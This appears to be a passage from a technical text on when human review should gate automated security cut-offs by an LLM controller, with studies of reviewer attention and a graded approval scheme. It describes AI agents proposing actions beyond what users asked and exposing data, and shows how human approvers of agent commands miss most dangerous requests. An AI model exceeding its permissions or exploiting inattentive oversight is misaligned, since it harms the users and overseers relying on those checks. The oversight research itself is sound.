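Timers, ceilings and saved configurations reduce the harm from a wrong cut-off, but an operator still has to decide whether a person should review a cut-off before it takes effect. Human review means either approving a cut-off beforehand or checking it soon afterwards. Waiting for approval gives an attacker more time, while checking afterwards leaves an innocent person locked out until a reviewer reaches the case.

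### How much time an attacker needs

The usual example of an attack too fast for people is the Slammer worm, which began to spread on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, puts its early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into 65,536, and at that speed they take 136 seconds. (Growth slowed after about three minutes, because the worm's own traffic had filled the networks.)

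Within an hour, administrators at many sites were dropping all UDP packets to port 1434, which Slammer attacked. These filters reduced the traffic from infected machines but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. They also did little harm, since hardly any critical service used that port. Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the ports for DNS or web traffic, filtering could have hurt legitimate users more than the worm itself did.

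The Slammer worm is a better argument for patching and inline devices than for an LLM controller. Microsoft's attack disruption took 128 seconds to isolate the machine at QNET, even without waiting for a person's approval, and Slammer could double 15 times in that period.

A few minutes can matter when the intruder is human. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. It reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, and that the fastest case took 27 seconds.

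Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, that the median time to this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the 22-second figure doesn't measure how soon anyone starts using the access. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Across all its investigations, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11, and in a case like that a ten-minute wait for approval hardly matters.

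### When nobody is free to review

A stronger argument for acting at once is that nobody may look at the alert otherwise. The training organisation SANS calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. In its 2025 survey, two-thirds of security teams could not keep up, and nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) also reports that nearly half go uninvestigated. A Prophet Security survey of 250 professionals, described in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), put the share at 28%. In that survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. Microsoft and Prophet both sell products marketed as relieving the problem.

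These numbers are for alerts, though, and few alerts lead to a proposed cut-off. Canale's simulated system isolated a person or machine 16 times a day. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take an analyst less than three hours a day. The difficulty is having an analyst available at all hours, since a cut-off could be proposed at 02:14.

In July 2026, Darktrace, which sells automatic containment, made the case for it in *When Guardrails Break* (Carignan, 2026). Carignan argues that relying only on human response is "not viable", and is mainly concerned about a company's own AI agents, which can expose data or change records before an analyst has time to investigate. But Carignan also concedes that a badly chosen response can "create more operational damage than the original incident", and says it is reasonable to be reluctant to let LLM agents contain threats on their own. Carignan therefore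 proposes interrupting one connection or tool call and leaving the rest of the user's access alone. Because a mistake would then do little damage, the argument supports narrow automatic actions better than it supports automatic action in general.

### What administrators thought in 2000

The mailing-list discussion that Rash started in February 2000 soon turned from forged addresses to whether automatic blocking was worthwhile. Lance Spitzner, who had written tools for Check Point's FireWall-1, preferred automatic alerts to automatic responses and admitted to once causing a self-inflicted denial of service with a misconfigured firewall. Spitzner wrote that most scans only gather information and seldom need an automatic response if the firewall already stops them. In the earlier inequality, A is close to zero for a scan that has already failed, so blocking its sender gains little even with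 a very accurate detector, though this argument doesn't extend to a thief who has logged in.

Marcus Ranum, of the detection company NFR, thought it was a bad thing for a firewall to change its own configuration. He half-jokingly made an exception for "real" AI, but expected it to take a long time to arrive and to be too expensive to use for watching a network. Companies such as Blackpoint already sell this kind of service, so price is no longer an obstacle, but that doesn't settle whether operators can trust the model's decisions.

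Robert Graham, whose company Network ICE made BlackICE, replied that the right policy depends on the machine. If attackers have definitely broken into a vital public website that holds nothing sensitive, its owner will probably leave it running while fixing the problem. If there is only a slight suspicion about an employee's computer behind the firewall, the company can unplug it and investigate afterward. The second response is harsher despite the weaker evidence because disconnecting one employee is much less disruptive than shutting down the website. Network ICE's products followed a similar policy. BlackICE Defender blocked traffic automatically on individual computers, but the company's network monitor could not reconfigure a firewall, and Graham thought few customers should let a monitor change their main firewall.

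Erek Adams opposed automatic blocking in an April 2002 message to the Snort mailing list, citing "personal pain" and corporate politics. Adams warned that one badly written rule that triggers a block "can ruin your whole day/night/week", and wanted the detector to raise the alarm and a person to decide whether the traffic was legitimate.

Check Point's *Block attackers upon IPS detection of popular attacks* describes a feature that blocks an attacker's address across a whole organisation after the company's intrusion prevention system (IPS) identifies a common attack with high confidence. Administrators can require approval for each block, but Check Point recommends leaving that option off. Automatic blocks last one day by default.

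Temporary blocking without human review is defensible for familiar attacks, where detectors make fewer mistakes, and the time limit corrects some of the mistakes that remain. But high confidence that traffic is hostile doesn't indicate how many people share its source address. When hotel guests share an address, blocking it for a day also cuts off guests who did nothing wrong, and a day is a long time for them to lose access.

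Elsewhere the change is less complete. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* puts adoption of automated incident response at 39%. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. Only a minority would trust a model to make decisions alone. Most wanted models to lean towards false positives, with a person checking the result. That preference is sensible for alarms, but if a company later removed the human check without changing the model's settings, the model would block too much.

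### What reviewers catch

Approval only helps if the reviewer notices a bad request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. People have shown it in aviation, task monitoring and medical diagnosis. Thurner and colleagues presented five dangers to their interviewees, and over-reliance received the highest risk rating. One manager said that when the tool works well, an analyst skips a check, then skips it again, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to that.

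The largest recent experiment concerns coding agents, and Anthropic, which ran it, had an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected an agent's commands as they worked. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

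The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have let through. Requiring both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, while constantly interrupting everyone. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic does not say how often the classifier wrongly blocks harmless commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

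Better information makes reviewers more careful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four interfaces. In one scenario, the request is to email a file to an approved auditor. This looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice data that the user had said not to send.

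| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests in this test were unsafe, and reviewers may well pay less attention where unsafe requests are rare.

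Evidence is mixed on whether asking people fewer questions remedies fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model passed only ten actions to the person, including all seven, and people blocked 54%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked the least, about 20 percentage points less than the first group after statistical adjustment.

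The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance what to allow or forbid. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to reproduce the fatigue of a night shift. But a company that marks every cut-off "ask a person" also avoids deciding in advance and leaves the decision to whoever is on duty.

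Many designs pass a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 low-confidence questions with suggestions from an AI, and 76 of the suggestions were wrong. People adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. An analyst who receives a doubtful case along with the model's answer may therefore add less judgement than the designers expect. Showing the evidence before the recommendation might help.

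### Analysts who disagreed

Experienced analysts working on real cases were less deferential. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre and built an LLM agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The agent could look things up but not change anything. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets and reused at least part of its text in 91% of them.

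The analysts were much more selective about the agent's advice. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action and closed the case without one, though in two of these somebody had already taken the action. They never added an action that the agent had not proposed. The agent had classified 38 alerts as benign, which left 70 where it might recommend an action, so the analysts rejected its advice in nearly half of those.

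The analysts often had information about the university that the agent lacked. For example, the agent repeatedly produced uncertain findings about connections to a Cloudflare tunnelling service, which can hide an intruder's traffic, but the analysts knew that students run their own devices and routinely set up such tunnels. A controller that had acted on every uncertain finding would probably have cut off a number of students.

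Nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right. The managers had chosen experienced people for the trial, and the analysts picked which tickets to give the agent. Still, the conditions of their review differed from those in the laboratory. The analysts signed the final report and were responsible for it. They rarely used the agent until it attached screenshots of its sources, which let them check its claims without repeating the searches. Half the tickets took more than 11.5 minutes, including interruptions, while Hossain's volunteers typically spent well under a minute on each request.

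The human defenders in the KTH experiment, who caused far less disruption than the automatic ones, also investigated for themselves. A reviewer with time, evidence and responsibility can apparently correct a model quite often, but someone approving the fiftieth request of the evening with one click mostly can't.

### Approval, veto or a later check

The best time for review depends on which kind of delay does more harm. Let a be the damage that a genuine attack does per minute, and b the damage that a wrong cut-off does per minute. As before, p is the chance that a proposed cut-off is right. If a reviewer takes t minutes and always decides correctly, the expected cost of waiting for approval is p × a × t, and the expected cost of acting first and checking afterwards is (1 − p) × b × t. Acting first is better when

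p × a > (1 − p) × b.

The review time cancels out because a slow review prolongs both attacks and wrong cut-offs. The test is then the same as the earlier one for whether a block does more good than harm, except that it uses damage per minute instead of total damage. The required ratio of a to b is therefore again about one-seventh for Canale's system and about 50 for the firewall in the base-rate example.

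Reviewers also make mistakes, however. Suppose a controller proposes 100 cut-offs, of which 12 are wrong. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop fewer than two of the 12 and delay most of the 88 right ones. Even reviewers as careful as Hossain's best group would stop only nine of the wrong ones, and they would refuse about 12 of the right ones. These rates come from other tasks, so they only illustrate the trade-off.

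The formula also works only if damage builds up steadily and a later check can end it. Neither is true of deleting files, because the loss is immediate and a reviewer who later disagrees can't restore them. Such actions need approval first, no matter how fast the attack is.

A third option is to announce the cut-off, wait a short time and go ahead unless someone objects. The three methods differ most when nobody responds.

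| Method | If the alarm is right | If the alarm is wrong | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | The attack continues during the review | A good reviewer prevents the cut-off | The attack continues |
| Short delay with a veto | The attack continues for the length of the delay | Someone has a few minutes to object | The cut-off goes ahead |
| Check afterwards | The cut-off starts at once | The person stays locked out until the check | The cut-off lasts until its timer ends |

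*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that an agent should pause if nobody answers its request for approval. This suits an agent asking to send an email, but when an LLM controller pauses, the intruder carries on. The controller's operator therefore has to decide separately for each action what it does if nobody answers.

None of the studies above tested a veto. Giving an analyst two minutes to veto a suspension uses little of an average breakout time of 29 minutes, but it achieves nothing if no analyst is watching. The person about to lose access may be better placed to veto it. The payroll clerk, working late in a hotel, would notice a phone message warning of a suspension in two minutes. The veto must require something a thief doesn't have, such as a second factor, because otherwise a thief who controls the clerk's session could use it. If the clerk is asleep, losing access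 for the night does little harm.

Reviewing a block afterwards also has a weakness, because an analyst who finds the block already in place, with a convincing explanation attached, has little reason to reopen the case. To correct for this, the tool can lift the block after a set time unless a reviewer renews it and gives a reason. Access then returns even if the team is too busy to review the case. An infected laptop should stay isolated until someone inspects it, so its timer can alert a more senior person instead of lifting the block.

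### Which cut-offs can run alone

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement for approvals. The software first rejects actions that are always forbidden, then lets low-risk ones through, and sends whatever remains to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. Automatic blocking needs a further test, the quality of the evidence, because an attacker can forge some kinds of it. Applied to common cut-offs, these tests suggest something like this:

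| Cut-off | Evidence required | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one packet or connection | A known attack pattern | None for each case, but regular checks of samples |
| Block one external address for up to an hour | A completed connection, and no sign that many people share the address | A sample the next day, and every repeated block |
| Suspend an ordinary account or isolate one laptop | An alert from a detector that the model can't influence | Within the hour |
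| Suspend an administrator, block a shared address or revoke a key that live services use | The same, plus a list of what depends on the target | Approval first |
| Delete data or shut down a whole service | Whatever the investigators need | Two people, and the controller has no tool for it |

The times are judgements that each operator should adjust after a trial in simulation mode. The last row calls for two approvers because one person can make a mistake, as happened in Cloudflare's R2 outage. The scheme keeps requests for approval rare, so reviewers have time to investigate. An operator can measure reviewers' attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a request they should reject and making sure that approving it has no effect.

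An IPS may detect an exploit sent from an external address to a company's web shop over a completed TCP connection. If the address is not on the protected list and a lookup finds no sign that it is shared, the controller can block it for an hour without human approval. The sender must have received the server's replies, the timer restores access, and at worst a few customers can't reach the shop for that hour. If the firewall has already stopped the exploit and no more follow, even this block gains little, as Spitzner points out.

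How much an automated system should block without human review depends on the evidence and on how many users share the address. If the evidence is a single UDP packet, the device should discard the packet but not block the address. If thousands of mobile phones share the address, the controller should drop only the hostile connection and refer any broader block to a person.

An administrator's account is a harder case because either mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the account logs in from an unfamiliar country at night and starts deleting backups. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backup and login systems to stop victims from recovering, so a ten-minute wait for human review could be disastrous. But a wrong suspension might lock out the one person who can repair the network that night.

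The scheme requires approval before suspending the account. While waiting for approval, the controller can end the account's open sessions and require a new login with a second factor, and the backup system holds all deletions for a day. Logging in again takes a genuine administrator about a minute. A thief with only a password or a stolen session is locked out, and one who also has the second factor still can't destroy the backups.

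Meanwhile the system calls the person on duty, who should ring the administrator on a number already on file. Help Net Security describes a criminal group that phones help desks and impersonates employees, so an incoming call from "the administrator" doesn't prove who is calling. If nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, the company can let the suspension go ahead if it has a second administrator and a tested emergency login. Otherwise it should hold off, because it might have no way to reverse a mistake.

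### Appeals

People in the European Union have a legal right to human review of some cut-offs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The regulation's preamble mentions the security of a service as a purpose for which a law may authorise these decisions. A 15-minute block on an address would probably not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, while losing a work account for weeks might be. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms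 to accept complaints for at least six months after they remove content or suspend an account over illegal material or a breach of their terms, and they may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. It exempts most small platforms and doesn't cover an employer that suspends an employee's account. Neither article obliges a company to restore access while it considers a complaint. Some security staff are unsure of the law. Among the European practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, one called the regulations "showstoppers" and another believed that no regulations applied to LLMs in their work.
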